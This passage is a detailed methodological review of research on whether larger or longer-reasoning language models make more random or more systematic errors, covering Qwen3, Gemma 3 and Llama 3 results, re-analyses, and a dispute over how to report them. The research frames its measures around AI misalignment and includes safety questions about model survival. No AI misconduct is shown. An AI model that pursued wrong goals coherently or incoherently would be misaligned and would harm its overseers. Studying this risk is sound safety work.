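so the random share rises with size if a is greater than c and falls if c is greater than a. On a graph with logarithmic axes, both quantities are straight lines, and the random share rises if the line for bias is the steeper one.

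For example, suppose a is 0.5 and c is 0.3. A model ten times as large has a little under a third of the squared bias and half of the variance. If the random share was 0.33 for the original model, it is 0.44 for the larger one and 0.56 after another tenfold increase in size. If both lines stayed straight indefinitely, the random share would approach 1 even as variance approached zero.

### Qwen3 on five groups of questions

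Hägele and colleagues sorted the 5,700 MMLU questions by how long the Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters reasons on them, and split the list into five equal groups. Within each group, they measured squared bias and variance for every Qwen3 size and plotted both against size.

Larger models were more accurate in every group, and accuracy improved fastest on the hardest questions. Squared bias fell at a similar rate in all the groups. Variance fell steeply on easy questions, faster than squared bias, so the random share of errors went down as models got larger. It fell much more slowly on hard questions, and on the hardest ones it fell more slowly than squared bias, so the random share went up.

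The table illustrates this with invented figures. The rows for hard questions repeat the example above. Squared bias shrinks to a quarter in both groups, so the difference between them comes entirely from variance.

| Questions | Model | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Small | 0.100 | 0.040 | 0.140 | 0.29 |
| Easy | Large | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0.029 | 0.14 |
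| Hard | Small | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.33 |
| Hard | Large | 0.100 | 0.120 | 0.220 | 0.55 |

The pattern was the same on GPQA. Bias fell at a similar rate in all groups, but variance fell much more slowly on the hardest questions, where the random share tended to rise.

The rise in the random share on hard questions as models get larger is less certain than the fall on easy ones. Hägele and colleagues call the rise noisy and write in one caption that the random share of the hardest group "remains constant or increases" with size. Reasoning length predicts the random share much better than model size does.

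### Grouping by the largest model's reasoning

Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions into groups using the reasoning of one of the models they compared, which could produce part of this pattern.

Qwen3 models of all sizes reason for similar lengths overall and have nearly the same random share at the same reasoning length, so size by itself should make little difference. But the hardest group contains the questions on which the largest model reasons longest, and a smaller model will reason only briefly on some of them.

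Suppose that every model, whatever its size, has a random share of 0.6 on questions where it reasons at length and 0.4 on the rest. If we label questions "hard" when the largest model reasons at length on them and "easy" otherwise, that model's random share is 0.60 on the hard questions and 0.40 on the easy ones. Now suppose a smaller model reasons at length on 80 percent of the hard questions and 20 percent of the easy ones. If all questions have the same total error, its random share is 0.56 on the hard questions and 0.44 on the easy ones. The larger model then has a higher random share on hard questions and a lower one on easy questions, even though both models have the same random share at a given reasoning length.

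The effect may be small, because reasoning lengths correlate across the Qwen3 sizes. But the rise on the hardest questions is also small. One could test the explanation by sorting the questions in Hägele and colleagues' released data by the smallest model's reasoning length. If the choice of reference model created the pattern, it should reverse, with the random share falling with model size on hard questions and rising on easy ones. A reference model from another company would be fairer than either Qwen3 model.

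### Gemma 3 and Llama 3

Hägele and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3 and with Gemma 3 models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. Accuracy improved strongly with size in both families. On the hardest MMLU questions, the random share of errors rose with size for Gemma 3, as it had for Qwen3, but not for Llama 3. On the hardest GPQA questions, it tended to rise with size in all three families.

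Neither Gemma 3 nor Llama 3 is a reasoning model, so the researchers had to prompt them to reason step by step. On GPQA, this conflicted with the examples in the prompt, which give only the answers. The models copied the examples and often answered without reasoning, which lowered their accuracy. Hägele and colleagues left the examples out for these two families but kept them for Qwen3. Because changes in the examples are one source of variance in the Qwen3 results, the level of the GPQA curves is not comparable between Qwen3 and the other two families.

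Another complication is that Gemma 3 and Llama 3, unlike Qwen3, sometimes failed to give an answer that the software could extract. In these cases, Hägele and colleagues recorded a probability of 25 percent for each option. This gives an error of 0.75 under the Brier split and 1.39 under the KL split, compared with 2 and 27.6 for a wrong letter. A model that never gives a readable answer to a question would also have no variance on it, because all its attempts would be recorded identically. If small models fail in this way more often than large ones, part of the change with size reflects how well the models follow the answer format. Hägele and colleagues note that these answers cause slight differences between the KL and Brier results.

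Graham and colleagues re-analyzed the MMLU data and confirmed that, on the hardest fifth of the questions, the largest model has a higher random share than the smallest for Qwen3 and Gemma 3, but not for Llama 3. But they argue that the rise may come from the measure rather than the models.

### Consistency when the wording changes

A rising random share does not mean that larger models give less consistent answers. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured consistency directly for 13 models, including six Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They had GPT-4.1-mini rephrase each question several times and used two automatic checks to discard versions that changed its meaning. Human annotators agreed that the remaining versions had the same meaning in 92 to 98 percent of the cases they reviewed.

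The models answered without random sampling, so any change in the result came from the wording. Faghih and colleagues compared each original question's result, such as correct or incorrect, with the most common result across all its versions. The mismatch rate is the percentage of questions on which the two differ. The table shows this rate for the smallest and largest Qwen3 models, along with the percentage of original questions they did not answer correctly. TruthfulQA and SimpleQA test factual knowledge, and the other two benchmarks test mathematics.

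| Benchmark | Not correct, 0.6B | Not correct, 32B | Mismatch, 0.6B | Mismatch, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 37.3% | 5.8% | 17.7% | 4.1% |
| MATH-500 | 41.1% | 7.5% | 23.3% | 6.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 79.6% | 34.8% | 21.9% | 13.7% |
| SimpleQA | 100.0% | 95.8% | 9.1% | 15.0% |

Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate and more consistent on average across the four benchmarks. However, the 14-billion-parameter model had a slightly lower mismatch rate than the 32-billion-parameter model on every benchmark except SimpleQA. On SimpleQA, the smallest model had a low mismatch rate partly because it answered no questions correctly, so its results could only switch between a wrong answer and no answer.

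On the other three benchmarks, larger models had fewer mismatches, but errors fell by a larger factor. On GSM8K, errors fell by a factor of 6.4 and mismatches by a factor of 4.3, so the small model had 47 mismatches for every 100 errors and the large one had 71. This ratio measures how wording affects single answers, not how much repeated attempts vary, so it is not the random share. The case is still similar, because the larger model is more consistent overall but has more inconsistency relative to its errors.

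Some of the remaining errors of larger models are also clearly not random. Hägele and colleagues cite research by Kim and colleagues (2025), who found that larger models' errors are more correlated, even between models from different companies. If two models made errors purely at random, they would agree on wrong answers only by chance. But the random share could still be high, because two models can each give the correct answer on some attempts and the same plausible wrong answer on others.

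### Networks that imitate an optimizer

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that searches for the lowest point of a function by taking a series of steps. In this artificial task, they could control the size of the network and knew the correct outcome exactly. They wanted to find out whether a network first learns where to go or first learns to get there reliably.

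The function was

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

where x is a position given by four numbers, b is the lowest point, and the matrix A determines how strongly the function curves in each direction. The curvature is 50 times as strong in one direction as in another, so the function resembles a long, narrow valley. The optimizer always moves in the steepest downhill direction by a distance of 0.005.

The experiment had three stages:

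1. The researchers ran the optimizer from 20,000 random starting points around the minimum, for 4,096 steps each. This gave them about 80 million pairs of a position and the step that the optimizer takes from it.
2. They wrote the numbers as sequences of digits and signs, and trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict the digits of the next step. The networks had between 47 thousand and 5 million parameters.
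3. They started each network from 4,096 points and let it take 2,048 steps. After every step, they added the network's prediction to the current position and gave it the new position as input.

During training, the network received only positions from the optimizer's path. In the final stage, it receives positions that its own earlier predictions produced, so a small mistake can lead it to positions unlike those it learned from.

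The networks always chose the most probable digit, so a network followed the same path every time it started from the same point. The variance therefore comes from differences between starting points, rather than from repeated attempts as in the experiments with language models. The error splits as in the Brier version, with the final positions in place of the attempts and b in place of the correct answer. Distances are weighted by A, so the total error equals twice the average value of f at the end of the runs.

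Larger networks ended with less error. As size increased, bias shrank much faster than variance, so the random share of the error rose. The random share also rose over the 2,048 steps in networks of every size. In the smaller networks, the rise ended at a lower level because they eventually could no longer follow the correct path and stopped making progress, which reduced the variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learn the correct objective before they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

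This conclusion depends partly on where the runs start. Suppose the problem is one-dimensional, with the minimum at 0, and the network always stops halfway to it. From starting points at 1 and 2, it ends at 0.5 and 1, so the squared bias is 0.56, the variance is 0.06, and the random share is 0.1. From starting points at −1 and 1, it ends at −0.5 and 0.5, which average to 0, so the squared bias is 0 and the random share is 1. The random share differs only because the starting points do, since the network makes the same predictable mistake in both cases.

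The optimizer may also contribute to the trend. All its steps have the same length, so it can't settle exactly on the minimum. In one dimension, a run that is 0.012 away moves to 0.007, then to 0.002, then overshoots to −0.003, and from then on alternates between the last two positions. Other runs end at other points close to the minimum, on either side. Even a network that imitated the optimizer perfectly would therefore have a small error, most of it probably variance. As networks get better at the task, the random share of their error should rise toward the share for a perfect imitator. In the example path that Hägele and colleagues plot, the largest networks follow the optimizer almost perfectly, so this limit may already affect the results.

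The experiment shows that bias and variance can shrink at very different rates in networks that differ only in size. It is weaker evidence about language models, because their variance comes from repeated attempts at the same task.

### The survey

The third piece of evidence about size is the 2023 survey, which concerns intelligence more broadly. Four people listed 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The participants did not know the hypothesis. Among living creatures, AI models and organizations alike, the second group gave lower coherence rankings to the entities that the first group considered more intelligent.

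For the 2026 paper, Hägele and colleagues reversed the coherence ranks and called the result error-incoherence. This label is misleading because the raters were not asked about errors. They were asked to judge how well an entity's behavior could be explained as maximizing a single fixed utility function (a score for how desirable each outcome is), how well it matched a consistent set of goals, and how far it avoided undermining itself. An organization could pursue many unrelated goals and still make the same mistake every time. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the question differently.

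Researchers can test directly whether an AI model's choices fit a single utility function. Graham and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Mazeika and colleagues, who gave models thousands of choices between two options and looked for a set of utilities that would explain the choices. The fit improved steadily with scale, the opposite of what the survey participants believed. But a model that prefers one option to another should also prefer an improved version of the first to the second, and in a 2026 study by Ajayi and colleagues, models at every level of capability often did not. These studies therefore don't clearly support the survey's result for AI models, and neither measures the random share of error.

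### The dispute over how to report the results

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM first wrote that coherence increased with model size in almost every experiment. After a commenter disputed this, he agreed that he had been sloppy and changed the claim to "remained unchanged or increased" in most experiments. He lists the artificial optimizer task and Gemma 3 on both benchmarks as exceptions, and considers the upward slopes for Qwen3 apparent noise. He pointed out that even for Gemma 3, the random share falls with size in four of the five groups and rises only slightly in the hardest one.

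The commenter thought it odd to treat the hardest group as an exception, since it is the end point of a steady trend. If increasing model size lowers the random share of errors on easy questions, and this effect gradually reverses as questions get harder, the hardest group shows where the trend is heading. The argument is sound if the trend continues on questions harder than those in MMLU and GPQA, but the experiment did not test harder questions.

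Sohl-Dickstein replied that the overall conclusion depends on how one weighs the experiments. He saw a robust rise in two of the three settings, the survey and the optimizer task, and a mixed relationship in the third, language models on multiple-choice questions. He concluded that increasing intelligence does not consistently reduce the random share on a fixed task.

Both sides can support their descriptions, depending on how they count the difficulty groups. If every group counts equally, RobertM is probably right that the random share is mostly flat or falling. In the hardest group alone, it tends to rise in five of the six combinations of model family and benchmark. The exception is Llama 3 on MMLU. Sohl-Dickstein's count is less persuasive because the survey did not measure errors and the variance in the optimizer task comes from a different source. Of the three results, only the mixed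 one shows how the random share of a language model's errors changes with size, so it should carry the most weight.

Claude Opus 4 had a higher random share than the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 on the multiple-choice questions about survival. RobertM acknowledged this result but set it aside because it belongs to the experiments on reasoning length. One pair of models on one set of questions does not establish a trend, and the two models may differ in training as well as in size.

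RobertM also objected to the interpretation of the optimizer task, arguing that the small networks' bias comes from a lack of ability rather than a tendency to pursue the wrong goal. Sohl-Dickstein found the distinction unclear, since a lack of ability can itself cause a tendency to behave in a certain way. Squared bias includes every consistent error, whatever its cause, so the objection does not affect the measurement. But it weakens the claim that larger networks learn the correct objective first. A small network that stops partway may have learned the right direction but be unable to continue. A larger network that gets further before it fails can then have lower bias with the same objective.

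RobertM also criticized drawing conclusions about superintelligent systems from experiments on tiny models. Sohl-Dickstein answered that scaling laws for a model's loss often hold from toy systems up to intelligent models, and that he trusts such measurements more than thought experiments. That is a good argument for studying scaling, but those laws describe total loss. The evidence for bias and variance separately comes from three model families and an artificial task, and the direction of the trend differs between families. Hägele and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Yang and colleagues in which variance first increased with model size and later declined. That study measured variance between separately trained networks, but it shows that a trend over a limited range of sizes can reverse.

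The dispute barely changed the abstract's claims about model size. In the first version, Hägele and colleagues wrote that how incoherence changes with scale depends on the experiment, that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings", and that scale alone "seems unlikely to eliminate incoherence". The revised abstract keeps these three statements in the same order but replaces "incoherence" with "error-incoherence" in the first and last. The abstract in the conference listing describes the relationship as "task and experiment dependent". RobertM had accepted that the statement about several settings was technically true but objected to its prominence, which has not changed.

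The blog post changed more. It originally claimed that larger models do not reliably reduce incoherence "on hard problems". The current version applies the claim to error incoherence in general and no longer mentions hard problems. The new wording names the measure more accurately, but it drops the distinction between easy and hard questions, which matters because the random share did fall with model size on the easy ones.

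The paper is inconsistent about how common the rise is. The heading of the section on size describes larger and more intelligent systems as "sometimes more incoherent", while the caption of its main figure uses "often". For language models, "sometimes" fits the results better.

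## What happens to the measure when accuracy changes

Error-incoherence can rise while a model's answers become more consistent, if systematic error shrinks faster. In October 2026, Graham and colleagues argued that this effect alone could produce the reported rise with model size. They tested this on the answers Hägele and colleagues had collected.

### An approximation for single-letter answers

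The argument starts from an approximation to the KL split. It applies when a model answers with a single letter, as the models did in all the multiple-choice comparisons of size. Let δ be the constant 10⁻¹² that Hägele and colleagues add to every probability, and let L be −log δ, about 27.6. A correct letter then has an error of practically zero and a wrong letter has an error of L. If r is the share of attempts that give the right answer,

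total error ≈ (1 − r) × L

The variance comes from the geometric average. Suppose a share s of the attempts pick a certain option. The logarithm of its probability is about 0 on those attempts and −L on the others, which averages to −(1 − s) × L. Undoing the logarithm gives δ^(1 − s). The variance is the negative logarithm of the sum of these terms over all options, and the term for the most common answer is usually far larger than the rest. With eight attempts on one option and one on another, the two terms are about 0.05 and 0.00000000002. If t is the share of attempts that give the most common (top) answer, then

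variance ≈ (1 − t) × L

bias² ≈ (t − r) × L

random share on one question ≈ (1 − t) ÷ (1 − r)

When the most common answer is correct, t equals r and the random share is 1, whether the model departs from that answer once in a hundred attempts or almost half the time. When the most common answer is wrong, t is larger than r and the random share is below 1.

Graham and colleagues scored four invented sets of nine answers with the original study's code. The table shows their results, with the Brier values added for comparison.

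| Correct answer | First wrong option | Second wrong option | Random share (KL) | Random share (Brier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 | 0.50 |

Under both splits, a model that answers correctly eight times out of nine has a higher random share than one that scatters its answers evenly. For even scatter, the approximation gives 1 and the code gives 0.940. The approximation is slightly too high there because three equal terms contribute to the sum.

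Over a set of questions with the same number of attempts each, L cancels out and the formula becomes

error-incoherence ≈ flip rate ÷ error rate

where the error rate is the share of attempts that are wrong. The ratio goes up whenever the error rate falls by a larger factor than the flip rate.

### Two models and ten questions

An invented example shows how this can happen. A weak and a strong model answer the same ten questions many times. The weak model always gets five of them wrong and gets each of the other five right 80 percent of the time. The strong model always gets four right and one wrong, and gets each of the other five right 90 percent of the time. If a model gets a question wrong more than once, it picks the same wrong option each time.

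On average, in a round of ten questions, the weak model gives 6 wrong answers, and 1 of its ten answers differs from its usual answer to that question. Its error-incoherence is 1 ÷ 6, or 0.17. The strong model gives 1.5 wrong answers and 0.5 answers that differ from its usual ones, so its error-incoherence is 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or 0.33.

| Measure | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | 85% |
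| Error-incoherence (KL) | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Error-incoherence (Brier) | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Flip rate | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Answer entropy | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The strong model changes its answer half as often as the weak model, but its error-incoherence is twice as high because it always gets only one question wrong, compared with the weak model's five.

Higher accuracy can raise or lower error-incoherence, depending on which errors the model stops making. Graham and colleagues write that error-incoherence climbs towards 1 as accuracy improves, which is true in the example but not in general. If the weak model improves only on the five questions it usually gets right, from 80 to 90 percent, its accuracy rises from 40 to 45 percent and its error-incoherence falls from 0.17 to 0.09. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models were also more accurate and had lower error-incoherence.

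The ratio also measures something real. If we pick one of a model's wrong answers at random and ask the same question again, the new answer is right 13 percent of the time for the weak model and 30 percent for the strong one, which are the Brier values in the table. Sohl-Dickstein had defended the measure on similar grounds in his reply to RobertM, months before the re-analysis. He wrote that AI companies work hard to reduce the overall error rate, and that the study is about what the remaining failures look like.

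The ratio does not fully separate the type of error from the error rate. Hägele and colleagues write in their blog post that measuring the relative contribution of variance "disentangles error type and error rate". This holds if systematic and random error shrink by the same factor, since the ratio then stays the same. It doesn't hold on a single question where the model gives either the correct answer or one particular wrong answer. The Brier ratio then equals the model's accuracy, as with the unit tests for coding agents.

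The blog post also describes failures on difficult problems as "predominantly incoherent". That claim is about the level of the ratio, so it depends even more on the choice of split. The KL split counts as random nearly all the error on questions that a model usually gets right, so the ratio can easily exceed one half.

### Four other measures

To check whether larger models are less consistent, Graham and colleagues calculated four other statistics from the same answers: answer entropy, the flip rate, self-disagreement, and the lapse rate. Self-disagreement is how often two attempts at a question give different answers. The lapse rate is how often a model gets a question wrong that it usually gets right. Only the lapse rate uses the answer key.

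On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, all four quantities were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in every family, including the two families whose error-incoherence rises with size. All four were also lower for the largest models on GPQA, on both the full set and its hardest fifth.

This is good evidence that the larger models in these families answer hard questions more consistently. The choice of questions makes the result more convincing. Graham and colleagues followed the original study and used the questions on which the largest model of each family reasons longest. If long reasoning is a sign of uncertainty, these questions should make the largest model look particularly inconsistent, yet it was still more consistent.

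But the result contradicts the original study less than it may seem to. For single-letter answers, the flip rate is the KL variance divided by L, and self-disagreement is the Brier variance. Hägele and colleagues had already reported that variance falls as Qwen3 models get larger, and that it falls more slowly on hard questions. The two groups therefore agree that larger models vary less, but disagree about whether to divide that variation by the total error and what to call the result.

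The other statistics do not separate consistency from accuracy either. A model's most common answer is at least as frequent as the correct one, so the flip rate can never exceed the error rate. A model that is right on 95 percent of its attempts has a flip rate of at most 0.05, whatever its errors are like. Rising accuracy therefore tends to lower the flip rate, while it can raise error-incoherence. The lapse rate covers only the questions that a model usually gets right, and these differ between models. A small model that guesses will count as usually right on some questions by luck, and it will lapse on them often.

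In their main text, Graham and colleagues attribute to the 2026 study the claim that coherence degrades with model size. This is stronger than the claim in the study's abstract, which is that the change depends on the experiment. Their re-analysis rules out one reading of the size result, that larger models give less consistent answers to hard questions. It leaves open whether a greater share of the larger models' remaining error is random.

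### Looking only at wrong answers

One way to reduce the influence of accuracy is to measure how alike a model's errors are instead of how many it makes. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (2026) sampled 20 answers per question on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. For each question where the most common answer was wrong, they calculated C, the share of wrong attempts that gave that answer. On many of these questions C was 1, meaning every wrong attempt gave the same answer. C tended to be higher in larger models and in models built for reasoning.

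This seems to contradict a rising random share on hard questions, but the two can occur together. On a question that a model usually gets wrong, the approximation above can be rewritten as

random share ≈ (1 − C) + r ÷ (1 − r)

The first term falls as the wrong answers become more alike, and the second rises as the model gives the right answer more often. If all the wrong answers are the same and the model is right on 10 percent of its attempts, the random share is 0.11. If it is right on 40 percent, the random share is 0.67, even though its wrong answers are still all the same.

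In other data, concentration does not change consistently with model size. In Althoubi's experiment with reasoning on, the larger Qwen3 model's wrong answers coincided slightly less often than the smaller model's on GPQA-Diamond and slightly more often on MMLU-Pro. With reasoning off, they coincided less often on all five benchmarks. He also cites Tan and colleagues' study, in which errors that a model repeats on every attempt were at least as common in larger models. Larger models fail on fewer and probably harder questions, so all these comparisons involve partly different sets of questions.

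Shen and Yao also asked models to answer directly and then again after reasoning. When Qwen3-8B's direct answer was wrong, it repeated that answer after reasoning 26 percent of the time on MMLU-Pro and 62 percent on MuSR, a set of story-based problems. The figures for a Qwen3 model with 80 billion parameters were 32 and 59 percent, so size again made no consistent difference.

Error-incoherence would also be hard to interpret in Althoubi's comparison of reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning on made wrong answers more alike, but it also reduced the fraction of problems on which a model was right less than half the time, from an average of 0.369 to 0.136. Those problems contain most of the systematic error, so having fewer of them could raise error-incoherence even as the wrong answers became more alike.

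### Whether the objection applies to reasoning length

Graham and colleagues re-analyzed the results by model size but not by reasoning length. Accuracy rises with model size, but it is lower on questions where the reasoning is longer.

Error-incoherence is roughly the flip rate divided by the error rate. If both error-incoherence and the error rate rise, the flip rate must have risen by a larger factor than the error rate. For example, if the error rate doubles from 0.20 to 0.40 and error-incoherence rises from 0.4 to 0.5, the flip rate rises from 0.08 to 0.20. This makes the length result safer for Qwen3, which answers with single letters. On GPQA, the original study's right-or-wrong split shows directly that the flip rate rises.

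The same reasoning applies to coding agents. Both the share of failed tests and error-incoherence rise with the number of actions, so the variance must rise too.

In the median split, accuracy was nearly the same in both halves, so the higher ratio in the longer half means a higher flip rate. A small difference in accuracy would not change this. For example, if the ratio is 0.3 in the shorter half and 0.5 in the longer half, and 40 percent of the shorter attempts are wrong, the flip rates would be equal only if the error rate in the longer half were 24 percent.

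*How Much Thinking is Enough?* also found that accuracy was lower for longer reasoning in DeepSeek-R1 and models distilled from it, but about the same at all lengths in QwQ and Qwen3. The Qwen3 result fits the median split, where the two halves had nearly equal accuracy. If the split were repeated with DeepSeek-R1, the halves might differ more in accuracy.

Calculating the flip rate and entropy of each half would still be better than inferring them. This would need no new model runs, since the original data are public.

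The approximation does not apply to the main GPQA results for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, because these models stated a probability for each option. A model that picks the right letter nine times out of ten has a random share of about 1 under the KL split, while a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on every attempt has a random share of 0. Being usually right therefore doesn't push the random share towards 1 in this format. Hägele and colleagues also ran these models with single letters, so flip rates could be calculated for them. Formatting mistakes eliminated at most 1.8 percent of answers for any model and budget.

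The objection applies more strongly to multiple-choice questions about safety. With two options, the Brier ratio on a question is the share of safe answers. Suppose a model gives the safe answer 60 percent of the time on questions with short reasoning and 90 percent of the time on questions with long reasoning. Its error-incoherence rises from 0.6 to 0.9, while its flip rate falls from 0.4 to 0.1. A rise in error-incoherence with length could thus mean that the model is both safer and more consistent on questions with longer reasoning. Hägele and colleagues plot bias and variance separately for these safety questions, so a reader can look for this pattern, but flip rates would be easier to interpret.

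### Attempts, zeros and answer keys

The number of attempts per question could also distort the trends. Hägele and colleagues say they know of no unbiased estimators for their KL and Brier measures, meaning formulas that are correct on average for any number of attempts. To check that 30 attempts were enough, they took 100 attempts per question by o3-mini on GPQA and repeatedly drew smaller samples from them. The averages over all questions stabilized at around 30 attempts. Values for single questions did not necessarily stabilize, because more attempts keep producing rare answers.

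If the attempts are independent, the standard correction for the Brier variance is to multiply the estimate by n ÷ (n − 1), where n is the number of attempts. This is the same as calculating self-disagreement from pairs of different attempts. On GPQA and MMLU, the attempts aren't fully independent, because they come in ten groups of three that share the same worked examples. The uncorrected estimate is then too low by between a thirtieth and a tenth, depending on how strongly the examples affect the answers. That could shift the estimate for one group of questions relative to another by about 7 percent of its value, which is too little to explain a steep rise with length but could matter for the small, noisy changes with model size.

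The KL variance has a similar problem, which is worst where answers are most evenly spread. A model that guesses at random among four options has a true flip rate of 0.75. With 30 attempts, the measured rate averages about 0.65, because the most common answer gets more than a quarter of the attempts by chance. If answers are more evenly spread on questions with long reasoning, this error makes the rise with length look smaller than it is.

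The number of questions also affects how stable measured accuracy is. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on three sets of mathematics problems. On one set with only 30 problems, accuracy varied by up to 15 percentage points between random seeds, but averaging at least ten runs made the estimate much more stable. Thirty attempts are therefore plenty for estimating average accuracy, although a spread is harder to estimate than an average. Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that changing the temperature could move a model's accuracy by up to 15 points, and that the same model's accuracy could differ by up to 8 points between computer clusters. Because error-incoherence depends on accuracy, models need to be compared under the same settings, as Hägele and colleagues did for all the Qwen3 sizes.

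The constant that replaces zero probabilities has little effect on single-letter answers, because L cancels out of the ratio unless the leading answers are nearly tied. It can have a large effect when models state probabilities. For example, a model might give the correct one of two options a probability of 0.9 on 29 attempts and either 0 or 0.01 on the thirtieth.

| Probability on the thirtieth attempt | Random share (KL) | Random share (Brier) |
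|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The two answers mean almost the same thing, but the KL ratio changes by half. If a model occasionally writes an exact zero after long reasoning but rarely after short reasoning, the KL curve will rise too steeply. Exact zeros barely affect the Brier version, which also rises with length, so they cannot explain the whole trend.

Mistakes in the answer key count as bias when a model always gives the true answer. They can add to the rise in the random share with reasoning length, as explained earlier, but they tend to hide a rise with model size. Suppose the key is wrong on 3 percent of questions and every model consistently gives the true answer to them. If 40 percent of a small model's answers are marked wrong, those questions account for 7.5 percent of its errors. If 10 percent of a large model's answers are marked wrong, they account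 for 30 percent. The random share could then be at most 0.93 for the small model and 0.70 for the large one.

### The replication record

As of early December 2026, Hägele and his co-authors do not appear to have replied publicly to the re-analysis. Their only known replies to critics are to the earlier posts on LessWrong.

The re-analysis uses the original answers, so it tests the measure but not whether the results hold for other models or questions. No independent group appears to have measured the random share of error against reasoning length, number of actions or model size on new data. The table lists outside researchers' contributions on each claim.

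| Claim about the random share | Outside re-analysis of the original data | Related evidence from new data |
|---|---|---|
| Rises with reasoning length across questions | None | Longer reasoning goes with more errors, but these studies do not split the errors into random and systematic |
| Is higher in longer attempts at the same question | None | Forcing a small model to keep reasoning made its output more varied |
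| Rises with the number of actions | None | Repeated runs of coding agents show how much results vary, but not by number of actions |
| Rises with reasoning length on safety questions | None | The 175-question study did not compare reasoning lengths |
| Falls with size on easy questions and tends to rise on the hardest | Graham and colleagues found a higher ratio on the hardest MMLU questions for the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, but not for Llama 3; four other measures fell in all three families | Shen and Yao found more concentrated errors in larger models; Althoubi's results are mixed |

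The length results have therefore attracted less criticism than the size results, but also less testing.

Some of the data for a replication already exist. Althoubi collected eight attempts at every GPQA-Diamond question from four reasoning models and measured the reasoning length of each attempt. Two of the models are from the Olmo 3 family, which the original study did not include. Eight attempts would be enough to compare questions with short and long reasoning, after multiplying the Brier variance by 8/7 to correct for the small sample. Splitting each question's attempts at the median reasoning length would leave only four in each half, so that analysis would need new runs. Bjarnason and colleagues collected ten runs per issue on SWE-bench Verified, which could be used for a replication with coding agents.

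## Why random error might grow with length, and what averaging removes

Hägele and colleagues write that they did not explore, in experiments or in theory, why the random share of error grows with length. They offer only two observations as motivation. The first is that variance typically accumulates over a trajectory (the sequence of states a model passes through) unless something actively corrects it. The second is an argument that it is hard to make a dynamical system act as an optimizer.

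### Why accumulation is not enough

Suppose a model's position is a point on a line and the correct result is at 0. Each step moves the point by a fixed drift b, which is the same in every attempt, plus a random amount with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s. The random amounts are independent of each other. After n steps, the average position over many attempts is nb, and the variances of the steps add up:

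bias² = n²b²

variance = ns²

random share = ns² ÷ (n²b² + ns²) = s² ÷ (nb² + s²)

The table shows the result for b = 0.1 and s = 1.

| Steps | Squared bias | Variance | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.09 |

In this model, variance grows with length, but squared bias grows faster, because the drift always pushes in the same direction while the random steps partly cancel out. The random share of the error therefore falls with length, whereas Hägele and colleagues measured a rise. Without drift, all the error is random at every length, so the random share doesn't rise either.

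The random share rises only if variance grows by a larger factor than squared bias. This happens if the systematic error is present from the start and doesn't grow. If every attempt begins with the same misreading, which puts it 10 units off, and there is no further drift, squared bias stays at 100. The random share then rises from 0.01 after one step to 0.91 after 1,000. This explanation fits the median split, where accuracy was nearly equal in the longer and shorter halves, but not the comparison between different GPQA questions, where bias also rises with length.

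The line also describes multiple-choice answers poorly, because they can't drift indefinitely. With four options, the squared bias under the Brier split can't exceed 2 and the variance can't exceed 0.75. The toy optimizer experiment is closer to a point moving through space, and the random share rose from step to step there. But those networks had learned to move toward a target, while nothing in the simple model pulls the point back.

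### Small differences that grow

A second possibility is amplification, where a small difference between two attempts gets larger as they continue. Amplification alone is not enough to make the random share grow, because it can also amplify the drift. If each step in the model above first multiplies the current distance from 0 by 1.1, the random share still falls from 0.99 and levels off at about 0.83.

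Amplification raises the random share only if the differences between attempts grow more than the error they have in common. Chaotic systems can behave this way. Tiny differences between two starting points grow quickly, but every path stays within a limited region. If a model's reasoning behaved like this, short attempts would mostly agree, so their errors would be systematic, while long attempts would scatter.

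Rounding errors are a good test of how sensitive language models are to tiny differences. A model's text can vary even at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable token, because the result of a long sum of rounded numbers depends slightly on the order in which the hardware adds them. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 hardware setups that differed in processor type, processor count and the number of questions handled at once.

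With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, more than 90 percent of one reasoning model's outputs on MATH-500 differed between setups, compared with 2.2 percent with a 32-bit format. Outputs diverged where two tokens were almost equally probable. In one example, "know" was more probable than "have" on one setup, by 49.75 to 43.91 percent, but "have" was more probable on another, by 46.65 to 46.64 percent.

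The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy and output length across the setups, using BF16. AIME'24 is a set of 30 competition problems. Of the four models, only the first two are reasoning models.

| Model | Accuracy, AIME'24 (points) | Length, AIME'24 (tokens) | Accuracy, MATH-500 (points) | Length, MATH-500 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 9,190 | 1.04 | 2,774 |
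| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 9,349 | 1.59 | 4,015 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 211 | 0.83 | 53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 119 | 0.94 | 124 |

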